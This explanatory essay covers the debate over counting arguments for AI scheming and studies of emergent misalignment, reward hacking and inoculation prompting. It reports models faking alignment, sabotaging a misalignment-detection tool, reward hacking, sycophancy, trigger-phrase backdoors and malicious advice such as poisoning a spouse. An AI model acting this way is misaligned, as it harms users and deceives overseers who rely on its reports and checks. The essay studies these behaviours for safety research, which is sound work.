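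### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one over another. The principle works for coins and dice, but Belrose and Pope point out that people design dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied the principle to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners. If we divided the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", we would give every event a probability of 50%.

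Bertrand's paradox, a standard example from probability theory, shows how much a probability can depend on the choice of outcomes. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
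- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all its options equally, but "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen.

In May 2026, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, applied the paradox to AI. A uniform distribution over "possible goals" may badly distort relative sizes within the range of minds that training could produce, like a map projection that makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. On this view, people should study the process that selects goals before they assign probabilities to the results.

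One reader replied that uncertainty about the right space doesn't help much, because human-friendly goals would occupy a tiny part of almost any space that nobody had tailored to include them. The response was that this is itself a counting argument, applied to spaces. In the response's analogy, clever animals commonly have legs because evolution selects for them, even though legs might appear in only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to build a training process that selects for safe goals as reliably as evolution selects for legs.

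The two sides ended up closer than they began. The critic accepted that counting gives some evidence, though weaker evidence the further the space being counted is from real training. The defender agreed that nearly all the work is in finding out how training changes the starting odds. To illustrate, the defender made up chances of getting a friendly system that were astronomically small for a random network, about 20% after pretraining and perhaps 50% after further training.

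Giving up indifference altogether also creates a problem. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith described a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Without other evidence, it is hard to avoid giving each resident about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. He argued that critics need to explain why it is reasonable to spread belief across the residents but not across possible goals.

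### Whether goals come before behaviour

Some philosophers keep a restricted form of the principle of indifference. Belrose and Pope cite Michael Huemer, who would apply it only to whatever most fundamentally explains the outcome. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, one could then treat goals as equally likely without treating behaviours as equally likely. One could therefore keep the argument for schemers while still rejecting the one for overfitting.

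Belrose and Pope therefore also argue for "goal reductionism", the view that a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people may describe the result as pursuing a goal when that is a useful summary. They reject "goal realism", the view that a model has a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that a separate engine would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for the current goal but might serve another.

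They argue that even when a system contains an explicit objective, the system as a whole need not pursue it. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, has a classifier score each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it searched through vastly more plans, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as a plan in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital's administrators or hacking its own server.

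Carlsmith objected to this view that someone buys a plane ticket to New York *because* they want to go there, and that an AI system which plans in the same way has a goal in a fairly strong sense. In the comments on the essay, another reader gave the example of a chess program. The description "it is trying to win" predicts nearly the same moves as an enormous table listing the program's behaviour move by move, and is far shorter. Judged by description length, the goal is therefore the better model of the program, whether or not a separate part of the program stores it.

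The evidence on simple agents partly supports Belrose and Pope. The two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different things, so they shared no single goal. But the agent still ran past the coin. If goal reductionism is true, scheming is less likely, since a schemer needs a goal stable enough to plan around, but networks can still misgeneralise in other ways.

Belrose and Pope play down this difference. They write that evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters. The commenters objected that selection works only on situations that arise in training or in the ancestral environment. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce reliably in their ancestral environment, but many people now choose not to have children. One commenter pointed to birth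 rates, which have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the modern idea of scheming, replied that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* should count programs, or settings of a network's weights, rather than functions, because many of them can compute the same function. In his example, the data points lie on a straight line. Counting functions makes memorising look more common, because only one line passes through the points, while a function that memorises them can take any values elsewhere. But a huge number of programs compute the line, since one can take the shortest program and add comments that do nothing.

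For example, suppose a computer reads a program from the start of a 1,000-bit string and ignores whatever follows the program. A program for the line uses 50 bits, so the other 950 can have any value. A memoriser needs 700 bits for its instructions and the stored data, and the other 300 determine its answers for new points.

| | Different functions | Strings that compute them |
|---|---|---|
| The line | 1 | 2⁹⁵⁰ |
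| Memorisers | up to 2³⁰⁰ | 2³⁰⁰ |

If we pick a *function* at random, we will almost certainly get a memoriser, by odds of up to 2³⁰⁰ to one. If we instead pick a *string* at random and keep it only if it fits the data, we will almost certainly get the line, by odds of 2⁶⁵⁰ to one. Both methods treat their options as equally likely, but the second leads us to expect generalisation because a short program leaves more of the string's bits free to vary.

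Belrose objected that a distribution that gives more weight to short programs is not indifferent, since it builds in a strong assumption about what is likely. Hubinger answered that this weighting doesn't have to be added by hand, because it follows from treating every bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. They were partly arguing about words, since a distribution that is indifferent about bits will favour some functions over others. Bertrand's paradox applies here too, and one still needs a reason to apply indifference to bits.

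Neural networks give a reason to count weight settings rather than functions, because training starts from random weights. Spare weights, like comments in a program, can vary without changing what the network computes, so one function can have many weight settings. The volume hypothesis holds that training tends to find such functions. Peleg and Hein's experiments show that gradient descent does not simply sample the weights that fit the training data, but counting weight settings is still a much better guide to what training finds than counting functions.

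This answers the parody, since a sensible count of weights predicts that networks will generalise, but it does not show that most of the remaining weight settings are schemers. Showing that would require an estimate of how much of the low-loss region schemers occupy, which nobody has made. Hubinger acknowledges that he has no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks, and has said that we don't understand weight space well enough to count over it effectively. Belrose doubts that reasoning about idealised programs applies to networks at all.

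Belrose and Pope also argue, in parody, that overfitting should be simpler than generalising, because an overfitting network could compute something trivial outside the training set, such as the same answer every time. As the bit-strings show, this argument counts only the trivial part, which is short, and omits the length needed to store the training answers and recognise when to use them. Whether the total length for a schemer is longer or shorter than for an aligned model is a separate dispute, which involves the length of the schemer's goal and the computation its extra reasoning takes.

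### When every goal produces the same behaviour

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applied the point about free bits to goals in a comment on the essay. "The goal is helpfulness" is one entry in a list that begins "the goal is aardvark, the goal is abacus" and runs through the dictionary. Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and if nothing determines what comes next, it will be whatever happened to be there. The counting and simplicity arguments lead to the same conclusion because a shorter specification leaves more bits to chance.

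Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 bits describe a capable planner, the next 20 hold its goal, and the computer ignores the other 380. There are 2²⁰ possible goals, or about a million. If the planner understands that it is in training and that good behaviour will help it later, it will give correct answers whatever its goal. All the goals fit the data equally well, and each is encoded by the same number of strings, 2³⁸⁰. The intended goal therefore has a probability of about one in a million, however many training examples there are.

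If the planner doesn't know it is in training and wants paperclips, it will try to make paperclips when it should be answering questions, and training will change it. If each informative example rules out half of the remaining unintended goals, about 20 examples will eliminate nearly all of them. The million-to-one odds therefore come from assuming that the model already games its training, not from the number of unintended goals.

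Byrnes makes this assumption explicitly. He says powerful AI will by definition be able to plan and deceive, so there is no point in asking how unlikely a random network is to have those abilities. He agrees that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence if there were other reasons to rule out models that knowingly scheme. He also says the CoinRun agents are far from capable of this kind of scheming, and he is unsure whether it is a good way to think about today's language models. Hubinger limits his claim too, since he thinks scheming is unlikely in a model that has only learned to predict text and worries more about the training that follows.

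Good performance on a test set is strong evidence that a network is not a lookup table, because a lookup table cannot work out the answers to new problems. But a schemer, a network with hidden motives, would do just as well, because it can work out the answers and has a reason to give them. Its description also doesn't need to get longer as the data grow, as a lookup table's does.

Whether a model forms its goals before or after it understands its situation could matter a great deal. Carlsmith notes that until a model has this understanding, training penalises schemer-like goals whenever they cost it reward. If the model acquires a stable, harmless goal in that period, the long list of possible schemer-like goals may never matter, but it may if the model's goals remain vague or change later. He suggests that before a model understands enough to hide unwanted goals, developers search for them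 with adversarial training, which puts the model in situations designed to expose them.

### Does "many goals fit the data" prove too much?

Zack Davis, a writer on LessWrong, at first thought Belrose and Pope had made an important and underrated point, and rated their essay +9. He lowered the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes, but kept arguing for the point in a later exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum.

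Davis understands a counting argument as an inference like "most lottery tickets lose, so yours will lose". This works for lotteries because every ticket has the same chance of winning. He contrasts it with a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about the coin's probability of heads is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is near 0.6 (the usual 95% interval is about 0.57 to 0.63). Davis asks what counting adds if one weighs hypotheses by their fit and simplicity.

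Habryka replied that one can count hypotheses and weight each by its relative probability, as any such calculation does, though he isn't attached to the word "counting". He claims that under every reasonable weighting he can think of, most of the probability falls on goals other than the ones people want.

Davis then turned to the version of the argument he thinks the public hears, that AI systems won't do what developers train them to do because there are many ways to perform well in training. His counterexample was the 2% result from CoinRun, in which the agent learned to seek the coin rather than follow one of the astronomically many strange rules that also fitted. He argued that if the number of fitting rules were a general reason for pessimism, it would also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction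 training, all of which work.

Some of his examples are stronger than others. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may still fail to recognise a cow on a beach. An assistant that follows instructions in a language not covered by its instruction training is a stronger example, because it still does what people want in a situation that differs from that training. Belrose and Pope cite broader evidence from John Miller and colleagues that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different. One commenter noted that the figure seems to compare scores on shifted data with ordinary test scores, not training scores. Even with such a correlation, all the models could do worse after the shift, and the best of them could share a shortcut.

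Belrose and Pope go further and write that deep learning must be strongly biased towards what humans want, or it would not be economically useful. Another commenter thought this got the explanation backwards. When a model generalises badly, developers guess what was missing from the data, add it and train again. Customers get the products for which this worked. The usefulness of those products is evidence that people can learn to steer networks whose mistakes they can see. A successful schemer would make no visible mistakes in training, so developers would not know to retrain it.

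Habryka's claim about "every reasonable weighting" may be true of weightings over abstract goals before training, but Davis's examples concern weightings after training on informative data. The claim applies to those only if the data don't separate the intended goal from its rivals. Byrnes gives one reason this might happen, and the standard CoinRun levels illustrate another, which doesn't require scheming.

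### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute comes down to whether data from training can distinguish one candidate goal from another. The answer differs between kinds of wrong solution:

| Wrong solution | Performance on new examples from the training distribution | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup table | Poor | More data of the same kind, or a preference for short descriptions |
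| Going right in CoinRun | Good | Levels in which the coin is somewhere else |
| Scheming | Good, as long as the model expects good behaviour to pay off | A bias against scheming itself, or training that settles the model's goals before it can scheme |

The rarity of overfitting mainly concerns the top row. We would expect overfitting to be rare whether or not capable networks tend to become schemers, so its rarity alone is weak evidence either way.

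If the data don't separate the candidate goals, their probabilities depend on how one weighs them. In the example with the 20-bit slot, every goal had a code of the same length. If the intended goal had a 10-bit code in the network's internal language, its probability would rise from one in a million to about one in 1,000, and a 1-bit code would raise it to one half. Neither side has measured these code lengths in a real network.

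Carlsmith replies to Belrose and Pope that the rarity of overfitting by itself shows only that training favours some solutions over others. Suppose we learn that Bob played golf last week, although his town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. This shows that Bob has preferences, but not what he likes to eat. Similarly, the rarity of overfitting counts against scheming only if it shows that training favours some property that non-schemers have and schemers lack. Consistent behaviour on training and test data isn't such a property, since a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity might be, but then one has to find out whether schemers are simple.

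### The estimate of 0.1%, two years on

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Carlsmith had estimated about 25%, but for the narrower case of a model somewhat better than humans that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has been trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. The two estimates are compatible only if such a model has at most a 0.4% chance of being built, since 25% of 0.4% is 0.1%. That is hard to believe when developers are trying to build capable agents for long tasks.

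The failure of the counting argument is also not enough to justify the figure of 0.1%. If an argument for scheming fails, the probability returns to whatever it was without that argument, which need not be tiny. Belrose and Pope offer some other reasons for optimism, such as networks' tendency to learn functions that change gradually, but only briefly. Someone who thinks Byrnes's conditions have a 2% chance of holding, and that scheming has a 10% chance if they do, already gets 0.2%.

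Models have since done harmful things, but much of this behaviour can be explained without scheming. Two such explanations, reward hacking and exceeding authorised scope, do not require a goal that outlasts the task. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. The experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which feedback made systems more convincing but not more accurate, is closer to reward hacking than to scheming, because raters rewarded the behaviour directly. A model may also exceed its authorised scope, for instance by using a system it was told to leave alone, simply because that helps with its task.

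Deception alone does not show that a model is a schemer either. Carlsmith points out that a model which cares only about reward in the current episode could fake good behaviour, or even try to escape, if that would increase its reward. We would also need evidence that the model behaved well in training *in order to* gain power later. Such scheming would count against Belrose and Pope only if it arose without researchers training the model to deceive or giving it a goal that called for deception.

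CSIS's guide considers it unproven that models have lasting goals of this kind, so there is no clear case of spontaneous scheming that refutes the estimate. But the harmful acts seen so far weaken the estimate's assumption that systems trained to behave well will do so wherever they are likely to operate. They also make the evidence harder to interpret, because a schemer and a reward hacker can produce the same transcript. Someone who thinks an incident is ten times as likely if models scheme should raise their probability of scheming from 0.1% to about 1%, or from 25% to about 77%. If reward hacking explains the incident equally well, neither probability should change much.

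## How pretraining changes which solutions are simple

The length of a goal's code depends on the network that encodes it. Developers of language models rarely teach goals to a network with random weights. They first pretrain it to predict enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on far fewer examples. After pretraining, the network can already write Spanish, fix programs and imitate many kinds of character. During fine-tuning, a solution is simple if it needs only a small change to what the model already represents, even if describing it from scratch would take millions of bits.

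### Description length, given a model

The conditional description length of a behaviour *f*, written K(*f* | M), is the length of the shortest program that produces *f* when the program can use the pretrained model M for free. In the two-part code, it replaces the length of the rule, so the ideal learner picks the behaviour with the lowest total of

K(*f* | M) + N × (average bits per answer)

Suppose a model has been pretrained on 128 languages, and the fine-tuning data consist of maths questions with answers in Spanish. Without pretraining, a list of 10,000 Spanish words at 30 bits each would take 300,000 bits, before any grammar. With pretraining, "answer in Spanish" takes only 7 bits, enough to pick one language out of 128. "Answer in Spanish if the question is about maths" takes perhaps 10 bits more, to pick maths out of 1,024 topics. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so a simplicity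 bias selects the broader rule because it is shorter, even though the data contain only maths questions.

Real models behave similarly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and capitals.

A prior over weights can also express this idea. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a prior that gives each weight an independent bell curve, much like the distribution of random weights at the start of training. For fine-tuning, it makes sense to centre the curves on the pretrained weights *w*₀ instead. If each curve has width σ, the logarithm of the prior falls by |*w* − *w*₀|² / 2σ² as the weights move from *w*₀ to *w*, so solutions far from the pretrained model have lower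 prior density. Volume still matters, because a solution shared by many nearby weight settings has more total probability.

What a model has half-learned also affects which facts it picks up. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, with their identifiers. Fine-tuning taught the model the identifiers of only 5.8% of the terms left out of the training data. One of the best predictors of success was whether the model could ever produce the right identifier before fine-tuning, when the researchers made its answers more random.

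### Insecure code and malicious answers

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in a broad range of contexts. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it did so 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. It recommended enslaving humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than the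 fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini did not give them unless the researchers asked for code.

Control experiments narrow down the cause. A model trained on the same requests, but with secure code as the answers, showed no misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Neither did a model trained on the original insecure answers when the users asked for insecure code for teaching. The insecure-code model refused most harmful requests, but it answered innocent questions more maliciously than a third model, which was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

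In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025), one of the study's authors, suggests an explanation. A malicious assistant would write such code much more often than a well-behaved one, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. An assistant that was malicious only when coding would also fit the data, but none of the examples shows the assistant behaving well on other tasks, so training does not confine the change to code.

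Some invented numbers show how this works in bits. Suppose it takes 0 bits to describe the careful assistant the developers started with, 10 bits to turn it into a malicious one, and 20 bits to make it malicious only when coding. A careful assistant gives an insecure answer once in 1,000 times if nobody asks for it, and the other two do so half the time. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, all three give it half the time. The totals for 100 insecure answers are then:

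| Description of the assistant | Nobody asked for the flaws | Users asked for the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 997 bits | 100 bits |
| Malicious | 110 bits | 110 bits |
| Malicious only when coding | 120 bits | 120 bits |

The answers are identical in both columns, but the shortest description is "malicious" in one and "careful" in the other. More insecure code would never close the 10-bit gap between the last two rows, because both descriptions fit it equally well, but examples of good behaviour on other subjects would. If a malicious assistant gives a harmless answer half as often as a careful one, each such example adds one more bit to the malicious description than to the narrow one, so the narrow description is shorter after more than 10 examples. Betley and colleagues found something like this when they trained a model to write insecure code only if a trigger phrase appeared in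 the request. The model then gave malicious answers only when the trigger was present.

Real models follow this arithmetic only loosely. In the example, two insecure answers are enough to favour the malicious assistant, but The Decoder reports that training on 500 different examples produced little misalignment. An ideal compressor would also switch completely to the malicious assistant, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave normal answers most of the time. It was malicious more often when a question resembled the coding requests, so it had learned something between the broad rule and the narrow one.

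### Where the malicious character comes from

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because emergent misalignment also occurs in models with little or no safety training. Evans reports it in base models, which have only been pretrained. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests.

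Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also with reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

To look for that representation, they broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into features, using a tool they had trained on pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened several features linked to misaligned characters, especially one they call the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less malicious. Further training on 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code had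 caused.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text that matched these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The change to the weights can be very small. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues caused the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a table of weights. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table, that means adjusting 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. But 10,000 numbers could hold far more than the 10 bits in the example, so the result sets only an upper limit on how much information the change needs.

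Some of these findings would also occur if fine-tuning changed weights that happen to affect many behaviours at once. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this by looking for the persona structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-weight model process the same text after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in its internal activity pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced malicious answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. When he strengthened the reckless-versus-careful directions in the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were malicious.

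This is good evidence that the structure existed beforehand, but it comes from one model, and the blocking also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf also failed to reproduce, at this scale, the large effect that the teaching request had on GPT-4o. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those fine-tuned on the same code with an educational framing did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

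*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes a general theory of this kind, the Persona Selection Model, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas and later training selects and refines one of them. The theory does not predict how coherent that persona will be.

Personas that aren't malicious can also spread. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes a later experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), all of which had fallen out of use. The model took on a 19th-century persona on other subjects as well. If it knew 10,000 bird names, listing these 208 would take more than 1,400 bits, while "write as in the 19th century" might take 10. That broad rule would be only slightly shorter than "use 19th-century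 names for birds". The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, which suggests that the shortest description differs between models.

### Permission to cheat

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that reward hacking can generalise in the same way. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the study. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with imagined criminals and to pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks.

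The researchers then changed the training instructions. Instructions that allowed reward hacking greatly reduced the broader misalignment, while strict warnings against reward hacking led to much more misalignment. Training rewarded the same cheating in each case. A model that cheats when the instructions forbid it fits the description "breaks rules when that earns reward", whereas a model that cheats with permission fits "does what the instructions allow", which is much closer to the assistant the developers want.

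In another part of the study, the researchers changed the model's associations instead of the instructions. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they trained the model on documents that cut the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, and this eliminated the broad misalignment. In terms of K(*f* | M), they changed M so that it no longer associated cheating at programming tasks with malice.

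Tan and colleagues tried the same approach on emergent misalignment. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out of the tests. Malicious answers became much rarer, although the models still learned to write insecure code. Training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused some misalignment, and the same sentence reduced it. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

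Their most direct test of the role of prior knowledge used an invented fact. They first trained a model to write in Spanish when a prompt named it Bob, then fine-tuned it on answers written in Spanish and all capitals. If the fine-tuning examples began with "You are Bob", the model learned a much weaker general tendency to write in Spanish. The prompt had this effect because the model had already learned to link Bob with Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching test that linked the name Alice with capital letters.

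In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report that the more strongly a prompt brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less the model shows that behaviour after training when the prompt is removed. This fits the idea of conditional length, because the weights need to change little if the prompt already produces the behaviour.

But the protection is incomplete. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts can still bring the behaviour back, and do so more strongly when they put the model in an internal state like the one it had in training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the method only partially protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also cites evidence that any fixed prompt during training has some of the same effect,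 whatever the prompt means, presumably because the model learns to associate the behaviour with the prompt. The prompt's meaning therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

Even so, a model's behaviour in training is not enough to predict how it will generalise. Two models can give the same insecure answers or cheat on the same tests in training and still behave very differently elsewhere, because the text surrounding those examples changes which description of the behaviour is shortest.

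### Good behaviour as the simplest fit

By the same reasoning, pretraining could also help. The intended behaviour is more likely to be the simplest fit to imperfect feedback if the model already represents it clearly after pretraining.

Early evidence came from work on weak-to-strong generalisation by Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* recounts, the strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes without access to the right answers. Some strong models were first trained on unlabelled material related to the task, and this reliably helped them recover the right answers from the weak labels. This suggests that a correct concept is easier to learn from bad labels if it is already prominent in the model.

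But the strong models also copied some of the mistakes. Suppose a teacher gets 20% of labels wrong, and the student needs only 10 bits to point to the correct rule. To reproduce the teacher's labels with that rule, the student must also record the errors, which takes about 0.72 bits per label. If an exact description of the teacher, mistakes included, takes 2,000 bits, it becomes shorter than the correct rule plus the recorded errors only after about 2,760 labels. If the teacher's labels follow a 20-bit rule such as "agree with the user", that rule becomes the shorter description after 14 labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as an example of a simple but undesirable rule.

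Its proposed remedy is to tell the model how each piece of feedback was produced. During training, every prompt includes a label describing the evaluator. After training, developers use a label describing a better evaluator than any used in training, and hope the model has learned how its behaviour should vary with the label.

The first of two small experiments fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on slanted political writing. Labels gave the slant of each piece, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the test used the new label "unbiased". The second trained a 7-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Pointing out a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Labels gave this suggestibility as 33% to 100%, and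 the test used 0%. These were the average results:

| | Before fine-tuning | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed on politics | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| False agreement on sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments but shuffled labels did not, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement. But the model was most even-handed before any biased training, so the labels preserved part of the even-handedness that the data would otherwise have removed. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles graded the political answers, and the researchers treat that result as only a rough indication.

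In the arithmetic experiment, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as pointing out the mistake. Without labels, a model that always agreed would have scored as well as a truthful one, and the models stayed about as sycophantic as they began. With correct labels, the truthful answer earned more whenever suggestibility was below 67%, so a label of 0% extended a pattern the model had already seen. Even then, three of the nine runs never became less sycophantic than the original model.

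If developers' labels misdescribe how raters judge answers, the model may learn the rater mistakes that the labels leave out. The model may also treat a label for an ideal evaluator as implausible and behave as if an ordinary evaluator were judging. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* acknowledges both problems, but argues that describing the flaws in feedback is easier than giving flawless feedback.

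### Which goal is closest

The hopeful and worrying versions of this view agree about how fine-tuning works but disagree about whether the intended goal or one of its rivals is closer to what pretraining has built. Internet text contains many examples of honest, helpful people, but also flatterers, villains and stories about machines that deceive their makers. If "help the user" and "win the user's approval" fit the fine-tuning data equally well, a difference of a few bits in description length could decide which one the model learns.

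Training can also favour a nearby solution over one that fits the data better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that, with limited data, it may favour a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one that has a lower loss. Pretraining could make the aligned solution the simple one, and it is encouraging that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment. But those examples restored a character the model had only recently lost, so they do not show that so little training would also produce good behaviour in situations no assistant has faced before.

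The distances may also change as models become more capable. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites Hubinger's warning that emergent misalignment could become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, since pretraining text seems to portray such systems much more negatively. The distances can also change within a single pretraining run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. As pretraining went on, the effect switched repeatedly between making the copies more misaligned and making them slightly safer.

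## Ways to measure how many parameters a network effectively uses

The description lengths in the examples so far were invented. To find out whether a real misaligned model is more complex than an aligned one, researchers need a measure of complexity they can compute from the trained networks. The number of weights doesn't work, because fine-tuning changes the weights' values but not their number. It is also a poor measure of complexity when networks differ in size.

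### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. The error first falls, because the model can capture more of the pattern in the data, and then rises, because the model starts to fit the noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a different curve, which they called double descent, where test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model keeps growing.

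*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak where models are barely able to fit the training set. The earlier example of fitting a curve to points shows why. With 20 coefficients, only one curve passes through 20 noisy points, and it may have to swing wildly to do so. Many curves fit the same points when there are 200 coefficients, so a preference for small coefficients can select a gentler one.

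Wilson traces double descent back three decades, to work by Opper, and reproduces it with a linear model, so it is neither new nor specific to neural networks. It is also less common in practice than its fame suggests. The standard demonstration in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) uses image classifiers trained with 15% of the images deliberately mislabelled. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers study how language models improve with size, perhaps because ordinary practices such as stopping training early remove it. Still, the existence of the peak shows that adding parameters can make the learned function simpler.

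### Counting only what affects the predictions

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined Belkin's examples without neural networks: decision trees, boosting (which adds up many small trees) and linear regression. They found that the horizontal axis of each graph combined two different ways of adding parameters.

Trees are the clearest example of this. Belkin and colleagues first added parameters by growing more leaves on a single tree, then, once it could grow no further, by averaging more and more full-sized trees. Test error follows a U-shape or levels off as the leaves increase, and it falls steadily as the trees increase, so joining the two curves produces a second descent. When Curth and colleagues switched earlier from adding leaves to adding trees, the peak moved or disappeared.

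When a linear regression has more parameters than examples, many solutions fit the data exactly, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Curth and colleagues proved that with *n* examples, this is equivalent to constructing *n* features from all the available ones, without using the labels, and then fitting only those *n*. Extra parameters improve the constructed features but do not increase the number fitted.

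To put the methods on a common scale, they used the fact that each one predicts by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. If *s*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight that the prediction for input *x* gives to the *i*-th training label, the effective number of parameters is

*n* × (average over inputs *x* of the sum of *s*ᵢ(*x*)²)

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and a fully grown tree predicts the label of each new input by copying the label of one example. That label has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so the squared weights add up to 1. Multiplying this sum by the number of examples gives 10,000 effective parameters. If we average 100 such trees, each of which copies a different example, 100 labels have a weight of 1/100 each. The squared weights then add up to 1/100, which gives 100 effective parameters. Averaging therefore reduces the effective number from 10,000 to 100, even though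 it increases the number of leaves from 10,000 to a million.

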